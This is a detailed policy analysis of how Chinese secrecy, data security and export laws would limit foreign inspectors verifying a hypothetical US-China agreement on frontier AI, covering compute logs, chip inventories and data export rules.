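# Chinese secrecy, data security and counter-espionage laws as barriers to foreign AI inspectors

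## What an AI inspector would need to see, and who in China could refuse

China's secrecy, data security and counter-espionage laws determine who may collect, see and send abroad information that the Chinese state considers sensitive, and they apply to private companies as well as government offices. An AI inspector would be a foreign or international official who checks that the United States and China are keeping an agreement to limit frontier AI (the most capable models of the day). No such post exists. If it did, an inspector would ask Chinese companies for records that these laws may well cover, and several parts of the Chinese state could refuse the request.

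### Why anyone would have to visit

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at RAND, an American policy research institute, argues that such agreements need checking because a government that holds back its own AI development while a competitor secretly presses on only weakens itself. Knowing this, a government may not hold back at all. The paper splits the checking into two tasks. The first is to establish that a state's declared uses of computing power are what it claims. The second is to establish that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones.

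In theory, much of this could happen without visitors. Baker and colleagues describe chips that keep a trace of their own activity, devices that intercept the traffic between chips, and meters that record power use. They expect that a determined state could get around all of these until much more research is done. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need much less preparation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) similarly concludes that many of the ideal technical tools do not exist yet, and that physical access to data centres can often substitute for them. It says inspectors could start counting chips and installing security cameras immediately, while most of the other methods need years of development.

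Both works make the large assumption that governments badly want the agreement to succeed. If they do, the first years of an agreement would probably rely more on people than on devices. Better devices would still require visits, since someone has to install a meter or a network tap in a Chinese machine room and return to check for tampering.

### The evidence

The simplest item is a chip inventory, a list of the AI chips at a site with their types, serial numbers and locations. Scher and Thiergart would have inspectors compare the list with the chips in the racks, then use cameras to make sure that the chips stay there. They prefer tracking chips through the supply chain to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make the chips and a developer can spread one training run over many buildings. In November 2026, American investigators were looking into alleged chip smuggling,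 according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The inventory could also help them, so China would have reason to worry about sharing it even if no Chinese law protected it.

To find out what the chips are used for, as well as where they are, an inspector would want the compute log, a data centre's record of which jobs ran on which chips, when and for how long. With the log, inspectors could do what the verification literature calls compute accounting. In an invented example, a site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. If inspectors can confirm that harmless jobs used 7 million of them, 200,000 remain unexplained, and a forbidden training run that needs 2 million cannot have taken place at that site alone that month. But ten such sites together have 2 million unexplained hours, which is enough for the run. This is why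 Scher and Thiergart warn that monitoring may have to extend to fairly small data centres, mentioning groups of around 5,000 chips that might jointly train a large model. An inspector who could visit only two or three showpiece facilities would therefore learn little.

A log can also be false, so the inspector needs proof of what a job was. Both works discuss rerunning part of a declared job with the same code and data and comparing the results. Scher and Thiergart would do this in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, and they call such a facility "a tall order". This request goes well beyond counting equipment, because the code and training data are among a developer's most valuable commercial secrets.

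Checks on model weights go further. Weights are the numbers an AI model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run the model. An inspector might need to confirm that the model being tested is the one the company uses, or that a model passed a required safety test before release. In principle, neither check requires the company to hand over the weights. Scher and Thiergart suggest a sealed computing environment that runs only code both sides have approved and shows neither side the other's sensitive material. They doubt that existing chips could keep out a well-resourced state, and a Chinese official deciding whether to allow the check would presumably share that doubt.

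Staff interviews are the easiest evidence to gather but the hardest to judge. An engineer's account may contradict the log or a colleague's account. Baker and colleagues call interviews simple and well precedented, but say their effectiveness is unclear because it depends on whether people can lie without being caught. They would add confidential channels for whistleblowers, and they count the work of national intelligence agencies as a separate source of assurance. The Chinese government would see both suggestions very differently. A Chinese employee who privately told a foreign body about a hidden training run could become a criminal suspect under Chinese law, even if the agreement treated them as a whistleblower.

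### The bodies that could refuse

Five Chinese bodies would obviously have a say in inspections. The Ministry of State Security is the civilian intelligence service and also investigates espionage. The National Administration of State Secrets Protection supervises the classification system. The Cyberspace Administration of China regulates online services and reviews transfers of data abroad. The Ministry of Commerce licenses exports of controlled goods and technology. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (the industry ministry) oversees telecommunications and much of manufacturing, and licenses commercial data centres.

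| Law | What it protects | Body most concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Law on Guarding State Secrets | Classified matters affecting national security and interests | National Administration of State Secrets Protection |
| Data Security Law | Important data and core data; also restricts answers to foreign courts and police | Cyberspace Administration, with the industry ministry in its own sectors |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Information about identifiable people, such as staff named in a log | Cyberspace Administration |
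| Export Control Law and the technology export rules | Sensitive goods and technology | Ministry of Commerce |
| Counter-Espionage Law | State secrets, intelligence and other material bearing on national security | Ministry of State Security |

These laws overlap, and permission under one is not permission under the others. A licence from the Ministry of Commerce to share a technology would not declassify a document that describes it. So an inspector with one ministry's approval could still be refused by another ministry, or by a company manager who fears prosecution despite that approval.

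Baker and colleagues point out that inspectors can treat a state's refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, and that an agreement can make refusal itself a breach. An official who turned an inspector away in good faith, because a secrecy rule required it, might therefore put China in breach.

On paper, Chinese officials can already demand much of what a foreign inspector would want. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration and six other bodies issued in 2023, require providers to cooperate with official inspections. On request, providers must explain the source, size and types of their training data, how workers labelled it, and how their algorithms work. They must also give technical help. In 2018, Ministry of Public Security rules gave police the power to enter machine rooms at internet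 data centres and to read and copy relevant records.

The 2023 measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt models that a company develops but does not offer to that public. Those unreleased models would matter a great deal to an agreement on frontier AI. The measures also require inspecting officials to keep confidential any state secrets and trade secrets they learn, so a Chinese regulator could not simply pass its file to a foreign counterpart. They create no right of entry for independent evaluators, and no outside evaluator, Chinese or foreign, is publicly known to hold a continuing right of access to a Chinese AI company. Anyone can test the models whose weights Chinese companies publish, but those tests do not show what else the companies have trained.

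### Where the talks stand

The US and Chinese governments are talking about AI, but the talks fall far short of inspection. They held one official dialogue in May 2024 and agreed later that year that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. Formal discussion of AI risks then stopped for two years, until Donald Trump's visit to China in May 2026 produced an agreement to resume it, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. When Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the two sides set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly because the White House now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI. The quoted commitments do not give either side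 a right to verify anything.

The agenda for November was similar. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the talks for Washington, expected to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* added that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Trump said that both leaders wanted at least minimal safeguards. When asked what those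 would be, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump a dezvăluit ce a discutat cu Xi Jinping între patru ochi*, a Romanian report that draws on Reuters.

The dialogue session was a separate event. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, and the Taiwanese outlet UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* gave the date as the 27th. No public account up to early December makes clear whether it took place that day or whether inspection came up. Nothing either side announced beforehand suggests that inspection would have come up. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, told The Straits Times in *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

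### What Chinese scholars ask for

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University gives the fullest statement of Chinese terms in a May 2026 essay, which *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* summarises along with several others. These are scholars' views and do not bind the government. Cai's first condition is reciprocity. She favours exchanging incident reports and methods for testing models, and says China would not accept a passive place in review or compliance schemes that the United States had defined alone. She does not discuss inspection in the summary, but applying her condition to it would mean allowing Chinese inspectors into American data centres. Washington would be hard to persuade of this at present. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that Trump said in September that the United States was ahead and that "I'm not looking to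 open it up". Some of the resistance to inspectors would therefore come from the American side, regardless of Chinese law.

Cai also wants cooperation limited to dangers such as cyberattacks, loss of control over autonomous systems and AI in nuclear command, and not used as a pretext for treating civilian AI, cloud services or open models as security matters. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University similarly calls a sweeping framework unrealistic and prefers narrow technical exchanges and joint or parallel exercises. Such limits are hard to reconcile with compute accounting, because an inspector has to account for ordinary commercial jobs to rule out a forbidden one.

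Cai's remaining condition is openness to other countries, particularly the Global South, and the government says similar things. In September, a foreign ministry spokesman stressed the central role of the United Nations, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reported that the ministry objected to exclusive groups in November, after the United States and nine other countries had signed a declaration on AI. An international inspectorate would fit these statements better than a team of American officials, though neither statement mentions inspectors.

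A more basic disagreement is whether AI development should have limits for inspectors to check. At a forum in Hong Kong in early December, several prominent Chinese experts rejected calls from the heads of the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI to slow AI development. DonanımHaber's *Çinli uzmanlar, OpenAI ve Anthropic'in yapay zekâyı yavaşlatma çağrısına karşı çıktı* quotes Gao Wen, a member of China's national AI advisory committee, as saying that development matters more than anything else. Gao would restrict only systems that can exceed their design limits or change their own goals. Gong Ke, who directs a Chinese institute for AI development strategy, proposed treating AI like civil aviation, with safety standards and compulsory incident reports. In his reported remarks, he did not go as far as proposing the international audits used in civil aviation, in which a UN agency examines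 how well each state supervises its own airlines.

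## State secrets and work secrets

China's legislature adopted the Law on Guarding State Secrets in 1988 and revised it in 2010 and again in February 2024. If a record in a Chinese data centre is a state secret, showing it to a foreign inspector without approval is unlawful, even if the data centre's operator is willing to cooperate. Most of the procedure for designating a record as a state secret is in two sets of rules under the law, one from July 2024 and the other from March 2025.

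### What counts as a state secret

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that affects national security and interests, has been classified by legal procedure, and may be known only to a limited group for a set time. The law lists six subjects that can contain such matters: major state decisions, defence, diplomacy, economic and social development, science and technology, and state security together with criminal investigation. A seventh category covers anything else the National Administration of State Secrets Protection decides to include. Communist Party secrets also count if they meet the same conditions.

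Science and technology is on the list, but a technical record is secret only if leaking it could harm China's security or interests in politics, the economy, defence, foreign affairs or a similar field. The law does not define "interests", so an official could argue that a leak would harm the economy without pointing to any military use.

The diplomatic category includes secrets that China has promised another country it will keep. An inspection agreement would probably contain such promises, since neither side would want its rival's findings published. Read literally, the law could then make the inspectors' reports Chinese state secrets.

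There are three grades:

| Grade | Harm that a leak would cause | Longest normal term | Lowest level of government that can classify without delegated power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top secret | Especially serious | 30 years | Province |
| Secret | Serious | 20 years | City with districts |
| Confidential | Ordinary | 10 years | City with districts |

The body that classified a matter can extend its secrecy term, and official lists can keep some matters secret indefinitely. But the law also requires each body to review its secrets every year and to release early any that would no longer do harm if published.

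### How a matter becomes secret

Classification starts with sector lists of secret matters. The secrecy administration writes them, alone or with the central body responsible for the field, and the Central Military Commission writes the military ones. The administration's *Provisions on the Classification of State Secrets* (2025) require each list to state every item's name, grade and term, who may know it, and the level of government at which it arises. The drafters must consult experts and the organisations concerned, but they release the list only to a relevant audience, and it can itself be a state secret. A foreign inspector, or a Chinese company's lawyer, may therefore be unable to find out whether a type of record is on it.

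Suppose a provincial department commissions a forecast of the power supply to a military site, and a sector list covers such forecasts. The official handling the project proposes a secrecy grade, a term and who may read the document. The grade must match the catalogue, and the term cannot exceed the maximum listed there. The department head, or someone the head has designated, checks and approves the proposal. The official then records the decision and its basis in writing and marks the document.

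Government bodies with the power to classify can delegate it in writing, normally for at most five years. The recipient cannot delegate it further. Organisations that often produce secrets can apply for this power. The 2025 provisions define "often" as at least six new secrets a year, averaged over three years. An organisation that produces a listed secret but lacks the power to classify it must start protecting it at once and ask a higher body to decide.

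A matter can also become secret without being on any list. Under the State Council's *Regulations for Implementing the Law on Guarding State Secrets* (2024), an organisation that thinks an unlisted matter meets the legal definition must propose a secrecy grade, begin protecting the matter and report it within ten working days. The secrecy administration then has another ten working days to decide. A record could therefore be withheld for about four weeks before the administration decides whether it is secret, which would amount to a refusal for an inspector on a two-week visit.

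The 2025 provisions bar officials from classifying trade secrets, matters that the public needs to know about, information that is already lawfully public, and information whose spread they cannot control. Most of an AI company's internal records are trade secrets, so a company could not turn them into state secrets simply because it objected to inspection. The provisions do not specify which rule applies when a commercially valuable record also matches an item on a sector list, so it would be unwise to assume that the ban on classifying trade secrets would prevail.

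### Whether a private company can hold or create one

A private company can hold state secrets. The duty to run a secrecy system falls on "organs and units", meaning state bodies and any organisations that deal with state secrets, whoever owns them. In the power forecast example, the department could hire a private computing company, but it would have to set the grade of the work, sign a secrecy agreement and check that the company could keep the material safe. The company would need to have existed in China for at least a year, with no criminal record and no leak in the past year. Its staff on the project would normally have to be Chinese nationals. Companies that build classified computer systems or develop weapons also need a formal secrecy qualification.

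The company could also create state secrets. If its forecast summarised or elaborated on classified data from the department, it would have to classify the forecast at the same grade as those data. Under the rules, this is derivative classification, which requires no separate power to classify. A state body can also give an organisation that does secret work for it the power to classify specified items.

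A company that does no secret work for the state has no comparable role, because Article 8 of the State Secrets Law requires only organs and units to appoint someone to protect state secrets. WilmerHale's *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024), an American law firm's client alert, claims that every organisation in China must do so, whether or not it is likely to have any state secrets, but the text does not support this. Like every organisation and citizen, such a company must still keep any state secrets it comes across.

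This makes a company's customers important. A data centre that serves both shoppers and the armed forces could run secret and ordinary jobs in the same building, and an inspector who had to account for every job would soon have to ask about the secret ones.

### Data that become secret when gathered together

Article 36 of the law, new in 2024, covers data that become state secrets once someone has gathered or linked them. For example, a year of fuel delivery records for every naval base might show which ships were preparing to sail, even if no single record was secret. The article requires organs and units to tighten security for such data and the secrecy administration to set up controls against leaks of this kind. Chinese officials justified the July 2024 regulations partly by the growing number of secrets in digital form, according to China Daily's *New regulations to help protect State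 secrets* (2024).

The 2025 provisions extend the idea to data that no sector list covers. If gathered data reach "a certain precision or scale" and meet the legal definition of a state secret, the organisation must protect them and ask the central body in charge of the field to decide whether they are secret. Neither the provisions nor Henan province's *Measures for Guarding State Secrets* (2025), which took effect in February 2026, gives a figure for precision or scale. The Henan measures require local organisations to encrypt such data, control who can open them and strictly limit sharing.

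An inspectorate that compared records from many data centres would be aggregating data in this way. Even if each record were harmless, Chinese officials might consider the combined records secret. Chinese organisations must prevent this, so the most likely result is a refusal partway through the inspections. An authority that had already let inspectors into some data centres could cite the aggregation rule to keep them out of others.

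### Disputes and decisions after the event

An organisation that thinks a matter should not be secret, or should have a different grade, can object to the body that classified it. If that fails, it can go to the provincial or national secrecy administration, depending on the grade and who made the decision. Until the dispute is resolved, everyone must protect the matter at the highest grade that any party claims for it. The regulations give this right only to organs and units. They mention no appeal to a court and no way for a foreign government to object. An AI agreement would need its own procedure for disputed records, including a rule on whether inspectors could see a record during the dispute.

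The secrecy administration can also decide after an alleged leak whether the material was a state secret. It has 30 days to answer investigators and can take 30 more, not counting time spent consulting experts. A missing secrecy mark is therefore weak protection for an engineer who shows a file to an inspector, even though the law says a matter is a state secret only if someone has classified it by legal procedure. The law also allows for discipline against officials who failed to classify something they should have, and the administration that judges the material afterwards helps to write the lists.

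A leak could occur if the inspector merely saw a secret on a screen, without copying anything. Under the secrecy administration's *Measures for Investigating and Handling Leak Cases*, in force since 2018, a leak occurs as soon as someone who should not know a secret learns it. It also counts as a leak if a secret goes beyond its permitted group and nobody can prove that no outsider learned it.

### Work secrets

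Work secrets are closed to outsiders even though they are not state secrets. Article 64 of the revised law covers them as matters that organs and units produce or obtain while carrying out their functions, and whose disclosure would have "certain adverse effects". Geotechnopolit points out in *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* that the idea is older than the revision. The Civil Servant Law of 2005 already required officials to keep work secrets. The 2024 revision added them to the main secrecy law but left their management to separate rules.

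The test for a work secret is loose. NPC Observer's *Law on Guarding State Secrets* compares the final text with the October 2023 draft, which required that a leak would hinder an organisation's normal work or adversely affect national security or the public interest. The final text requires only some adverse effect. The law sets three grades and maximum secrecy terms for state secrets, but not for work secrets. Central bodies write the lists of work secrets for their own fields and file them with the secrecy administration. The 2024 regulations provide for disciplining staff responsible for a serious leak.

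WilmerHale fears that the term "work secrets" could cover information that companies obtain through ordinary research and checks on business partners. Geotechnopolit argues that the duty to protect work secrets falls mainly on government staff, and compares them to the American category of controlled unclassified information, which officials must handle carefully although it is not classified. Article 64 supports Geotechnopolit's view of who has to protect the information, since it applies only to organs and units.

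Inspectors would still encounter work secrets, because the category includes information that officials obtain from others. For example, an AI company that had filed a report on a training run with its regulator might be free to show inspectors its own copy, but the regulator might treat the filed copy as a work secret and refuse to confirm that the two matched. An inspector looking for falsified records would want that confirmation.

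A file might remain restricted even after it is declassified. The Henan measures require organisations to treat a former state secret as a work secret if it meets the conditions for one, and to get the original classifier's consent before publishing it.

### Giving state secrets to foreigners

China has a lawful route for sharing state secrets with foreigners. Under the 2010 law, an organisation that needed to share a secret had to apply to the competent department of the central or provincial government and sign a secrecy agreement with the recipient. The 2024 law no longer names the approving body. Article 37 requires organisations to follow the relevant state rules when they give secrets to anyone abroad, to a foreign organisation's office in China, or to foreign staff who need them for their work. The July 2024 regulations also require the organisation to review and assess the disclosure,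 sign a secrecy agreement and make sure the recipient complies.

The published texts therefore set out the terms but do not specify who gives final approval. In *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect*, the American law firm Morrison Foerster expected further rules on this point, perhaps modelled on those for data exports.

The Chinese organisation has to seek approval itself, so an inspector could only ask it to do so. The 2025 provisions also require the original classifier's consent before anyone from an organisation outside the permitted group can learn a secret. A data centre with secret work from five state bodies might need five consents before it could show an inspector one complete log.

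The rules on handling secret documents could accommodate an inspector who reads a file under supervision in China far more easily than one who needs to take a copy home. People may read secret documents only in places that meet secrecy standards. Copying or excerpting them requires permission, and each copy needs the same protection as the original. Nobody may post or ship secret material abroad, and carrying it across the border requires approval. Top-secret material may not leave the country unless the state has made an exception.

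Access to the building may also require approval. The law forbids organisations from opening military zones, or other sites that are state secrets, without permission from the relevant authorities.

If the Chinese government wanted inspections to work, it could avoid many of these approvals by declassifying the agreed records in advance. The body that classified a matter, or its superior, can declassify it early, and the bodies that wrote a sector list can remove the item from it. A general decision would serve inspectors better than a separate application for each file.

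### Penalties for unlawful disclosure

The State Secrets Law lists violations such as illegally obtaining, holding or copying secrets, but it leaves the punishment of crimes to the Criminal Law. Article 111 of that law applies to anyone who steals, spies out, buys or unlawfully provides state secrets or intelligence for an organisation or person outside China. The usual sentence is five to ten years in prison. Minor cases carry up to five years or a lighter penalty, and especially serious ones carry ten years to life. Another article allows the death penalty if the harm to the state is especially grave.

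A 2001 interpretation by the Supreme People's Court ties these sentences to the grade of the secret. One top-secret item is enough for the range of ten years to life, while a single item at the lowest grade normally counts as a minor case. The interpretation also covers unmarked material if the person knew or should have known that it affected national security and interests. The offence extends beyond classified matter to "intelligence", which is non-public information that affects national security and interests and could include some work secrets.

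A Chinese engineer who gave an inspector a file without approval would clearly risk prosecution under Article 111. A manager's verbal encouragement would offer little protection, so the engineer would want written approval from a body with the power to grant it. That approval would be difficult to get because the published law does not name the body.

### Whether the 2024 revision made the law broader

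WilmerHale argues that the definition of a state secret remains ambiguous and gives the government wide discretion over whom to prosecute. It is especially worried by a clause on delegating the power to classify, because companies would be less certain about what they may disclose if more officials made such decisions. Both WilmerHale and Morrison Foerster present delegation as a measure for urgent cases, but the grounds in the 2025 provisions are more bureaucratic. The secrecy administration can grant the power when an applicant has no superior body or when its secrets span several fields. It can also do so in other cases that it considers necessary, so the worry about discretion is reasonable, though the emphasis on urgency is misplaced.

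According to Geotechnopolit, foreign readers have exaggerated the revision, most of which updates the law for new technology or clarifies existing practice. Regulations from 2014, for example, already let secrecy officials question people and examine documents. *China and Hong Kong Expand Protections Over State Secrets*, by the American law firm Winston & Strawn, similarly calls most of the changes "modernization updates". NPC Observer's comparison supports this view on the central provisions, showing that the definition, the subject categories, the three grades and their maximum terms are the same in the 2010 and 2024 texts.

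But this does not answer WilmerHale's complaint about ambiguity, because an old definition can still be open-ended. A better reply is that the revision added some limits. Sector lists must now be "necessary and reasonable", a phrase legislators added after some members warned against classifying too much. The law also encourages officials to mark which passages are secret, so that one sensitive sentence need not keep the whole document secret.

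This restraint may not help an inspector much. It binds the people who write the lists, which outsiders may not be allowed to read. An official deciding about a particular file also has good reason to be cautious. Officials can be disciplined if wrongly classifying a matter, or wrongly leaving it unclassified, has serious consequences, but a leak can also lead to a criminal case. An official in doubt would probably keep the file closed unless the central government had clearly ordered its release.

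## Important data and core data

A record that is not a state secret can still be off limits to an inspector, because China also grades ordinary commercial data by the harm their loss could do. The main statute is the Data Security Law, in force since September 2021. DigiChina's *Data Security Law of the People’s Republic of China* (2021), a Stanford University translation, defines data as any record of information "in electronic or other form". The definition therefore covers printed chip inventories as well as server logs.

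### Ordinary, important and core data

The law grades data by their importance to the economy and society, and by the damage that would follow if someone altered, destroyed, leaked or misused them. Core data, the highest grade, concern national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods or major public interests. The law requires stricter management of core data but does not specify what that management involves. Important data are the next grade, and all other data are ordinary data.

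The 2021 law did not define important data, but the State Council's *Regulation on Network Data Security Management* (2024), in force since January 2025, does. It covers data that belong to a particular field, group or region, or reach a certain precision and scale, and that could directly endanger national security, the running of the economy, social stability or public health and safety if leaked or tampered with. The word "directly" ought to exclude remote harms, such as a company losing customers to a rival. The 2025 secrecy provisions use almost the same phrase as "precision and scale" for gathered data, and neither text gives a figure.

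The regulation leaves core data to separate state rules. Beijing's 2026 data export rules also exclude core data from the city's export scheme, and neither text gives companies a way to apply to send core data abroad. Inspectors can expect core data to be unavailable unless the central leadership decides otherwise. That decision would probably have to come from the central body for national security, which sets data policy and coordinates the ministries under the Data Security Law.

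### How important data differ from state secrets

| | State secret | Important data |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | A body with the power to classify, normally working from a sector list | The company identifies and declares the data; a regional or sector authority confirms |
| Who may hold them | A limited group of people | Any company that meets the security duties |
| Usual penalty for unlawfully giving them to foreigners | Prison | Fines of 100,000 to 10 million yuan for the company and 10,000 to 1 million yuan for each responsible person |

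A company that holds important data must put a member of its management in charge of data security. Every year it must send a risk assessment to an authority at provincial level or above, listing the types, quantity and storage location of the data but not their contents. The authority passes the report to the cyberspace office and the police. Chinese officials should therefore know, before any inspector arrives, which records at a site the company treats as important data.

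The fines in the table are for unlawfully sending important data abroad, and the upper figures apply to serious cases. Authorities can also suspend the business or revoke its licence. A company that breaks the rules on core data in a way that endangers national sovereignty, security or development interests faces a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan.

An engineer who breaches the Data Security Law could face prosecution as well as a fine, because the law preserves criminal liability for any breach that is also a crime. Prosecutors could argue that some important data are "intelligence" under Article 111 of the Criminal Law.

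### How data come to be important

A national coordinating group, set up by the central body for national security, arranges for ministries and regions to write catalogues of important data. *Unpacking the Final Regulations on Network Data Security Management*, by USCBC, an association of American companies that do business in China, notes that local and sector regulators can still write their own catalogues under national classification standards. The general national standard dates from 2024, as do the industry and telecoms guides cited in Beijing's rules.

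Under Beijing's rules, officials first apply any standard that the sector's regulator has published or circulated within the industry. If there is none, they use the city's own reference rules. A foreign inspector might never see a standard that circulates only within an industry. This problem is milder than the one with secret sector lists, because the company should at least know what the standard contains.

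The company must also examine its own records and declare any important data. The authority then confirms the grade by notifying the company or announcing it publicly. Since March 2024, a company that has identified and declared its data as the rules require has not needed the security assessment for exporting important data unless an authority has told it, or announced publicly, that the data are important.

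This exemption would help an inspectorate more than anything else in the data rules. The Cyberspace Administration introduced it, and the State Council repeated it in the 2024 regulation. Geopolitechs (2024), in *China's new data security regulation dropped provisions allowing government to access data*, explains that a State Council regulation ranks above the rules of a single department. The Cyberspace Administration therefore could not now withdraw the exemption alone.

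But the exemption lasts only until an authority designates the data as important. Beijing's rules require officials to update the city's list promptly if outgoing data may affect national security, and an official who disliked an inspection could notify the company of a designation a week before the inspection began. The Data Security Law also provides for a national security review of any data handling that may affect national security, and the reviewers' decision is final. The secrecy and technology export rules still apply as well.

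### AI, chips and computing in the local lists

The March 2024 provisions also let free-trade zones write their own lists of data that need approval before export. Guantao, a Chinese law firm, explains that a provincial committee approves each list and the zone then files it with the national cyberspace and data authorities. In a sector the list covers, data not on it can leave China freely once the company has registered to use the list.

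Beijing's negative list for cross-border data transfers now applies to the whole city. The city issued it on 11 May 2026, and it covers nine sectors, including AI (Beijing Municipal Government, *Cross-Border Data Transfer Negative List Measures Benefit Businesses Across Beijing*, 2026). The list, *中国（北京）自由贸易试验区、国家服务业扩大开放综合示范区数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025 版）*, classifies as important the high-value, sensitive data that AI companies collect or produce during development and that bear on the industry's competitiveness. Examples include algorithm source code, data on key components, foundation model data and test data. An inspector would need the source code to rerun part of a training job and might need the test data to check a safety test.

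The notes to the AI section limit it to exports of training data in the form of text, speech and images, and define training data as input samples for a machine learning model. Source code is not an input sample, so the notes conflict with the examples, which include it. A cautious company would probably follow the examples and seek approval.

Competitiveness is also a looser test than the State Council's, which requires a direct danger. A city's list ranks below a State Council regulation, so a company could argue that Beijing's list is too broad, but it seems to have little reason to do so for the sake of foreign inspectors.

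For hardware, the city's reference rules matter more than its list. Their examples of important data include:

- advanced technology for designing and making chips
- the design data, algorithms and architecture of major computing equipment
- the domestically produced share of important electronic components
- performance, operating and maintenance data for important networks and information systems
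- personal information on more than 10 million people, which would cover the user records of a popular chatbot

A chip inventory that named every manufacturer would help an outsider estimate the share of chips from domestic manufacturers. Whether a particular data centre's records count as important or core data depends largely on what officials consider "major" or "important".

One entry on the list covers customs data on key companies in industries that include chip manufacturing and AI. These count as important data once a logistics firm handles a quarter of such a company's import and export records in a year, or more than 1,000 of its declarations. Scher and Thiergart's preferred method, tracking chips through the supply chain, would probably require data of this kind, so the entry would affect inspectors even if they never entered a data centre.

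Shanghai's list is less relevant because it has no general section on AI, computing or chips. *中国（上海）自由贸易试验区及临港新片区、国家服务业扩大开放综合试点地区（上海）数据出境管理清单（负面清单）（2025版）* (copy from CCPIT, a state trade promotion body) covers reinsurance, shipping, retail and hospitality, and weather. It treats certain weather data sets for AI as important data but exempts weather models and the data sets they generate. The national rules apply to any sector the list leaves out, so the lack of a general AI section gives Shanghai AI companies no special freedom.

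### The security assessment

A company must pass a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration before it sends important data abroad. The *Measures for Security Assessment of Outbound Data Transfers*, in force since September 2022, set out how to apply. The company must first assess the risks itself, examining whether the transfer is lawful and necessary, how sensitive the data are, and whether the foreign recipient can protect them.

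An official template for this self-assessment also asks about the company's ownership, the data centres involved, the transmission route and any other foreign party that would later receive the data. The company must complete the self-assessment within the three months before it applies. It submits the application through the provincial cyberspace office, and the national office decides.

In Beijing, a company must register before it can use the city's list. District officials have ten working days to review the papers, and city bodies then have ten more to check the result. The company could therefore wait four weeks to learn whether its data need a national assessment. The registration lasts three years, so a company could complete it long before an inspection.

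The national procedure suits planned transfers much better than investigations. Under the State Council's regulation, a company that passes the assessment may not exceed the purpose, scope, type and scale of data stated in it. Suppose a company has approval to send inspectors its compute logs for March, and they find an unexplained gap on the last day. They would also want the April logs, which the company would need a new approval to send. An agreement could reduce this problem if the original application covered every type of record that inspectors might request, but a broad application would also look riskier to the officials who assess it.

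Before providing important data to anyone, a company must also consider whether its contract with the recipient would effectively hold the recipient to its security obligations. This requirement suits recipients such as a foreign supplier or parent company. A foreign government would be an unusual party to such a contract, and a Chinese company could hardly expect to enforce it against one.

The regulation allows treaty terms to replace the usual conditions for sending personal information abroad. It has no matching clause for important data. The government could still make an exception for inspections, because the 2022 measures give way to any law or State Council regulation that provides otherwise. But a company could not safely assume that signing an AI agreement had changed the rules for important data.

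Some data centres may also fall under the Cybersecurity Law, which requires operators of critical information infrastructure (networks and systems the state has designated as vital) to store important data in China. *After Ten Years, China Amended its Cybersecurity Law* (Geopolitechs, 2025) reports that the amended law kept this requirement and leaves breaches to be punished under other laws. It also describes complaints from foreign businesses that vague security standards can delay or block routine transfers. A foreign inspector's request would not be routine, so it could face at least the same obstacles.

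### Reading a screen inside China

The export assessment applies only if the company provides data abroad, which raises the question of whether showing a screen to a visiting foreigner counts. In July 2022, the Cyberspace Administration described two main kinds of export when answering journalists' questions about the new measures. The first is sending data collected in China to be stored abroad, and the second is keeping data in China where overseas institutions, organisations or individuals can access or call them up.

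Remote access from abroad therefore counts as an export, even if nobody downloads a file. If a camera feed or live compute log contained important data, the company would need to pass an assessment before officials in Washington could view it. This would seriously limit monitoring between visits.

The 2022 answer does not mention a foreigner who reads the same log in a Beijing machine room. The Chinese word for "overseas" here, 境外, literally means "outside the territory" and could describe either where the readers are or where they come from. If it describes location, no data leaves the territory when an inspector reads the log in Beijing. But an American inspector would be an overseas individual anywhere if the word describes origin, so opening the log on site would be an export.

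Location seems the more natural interpretation, because the measures cover data that a company provides "to outside the territory", which suggests that the data have to leave the country. The Ministry of Transport's *汽车数据出境安全指引（2025 版）（征求意见稿）*, a draft guide to exporting car data, starts from the same condition but also counts queries, retrieval and downloads by overseas bodies as exports. A query may involve only looking at data, and an inspector's employer is still an overseas body while the inspector is in China. The draft applies only to cars, and Beijing's list already cites a 2026 edition, so it is weak evidence either way. A company's lawyer would want a written answer from the Cyberspace Administration before letting an inspector see the data.

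Even if on-site reading is not an export, a company that lets an inspector read important data is providing it to someone else. Under the State Council's regulation, the company would have to assess the risks first, unless it was carrying out a legal duty. A Chinese law requiring companies to admit inspectors could create that duty. Article 36 of the Data Security Law restricts giving data to foreign courts and law enforcement bodies. It depends on who receives the data, so it could apply wherever the inspector sat.

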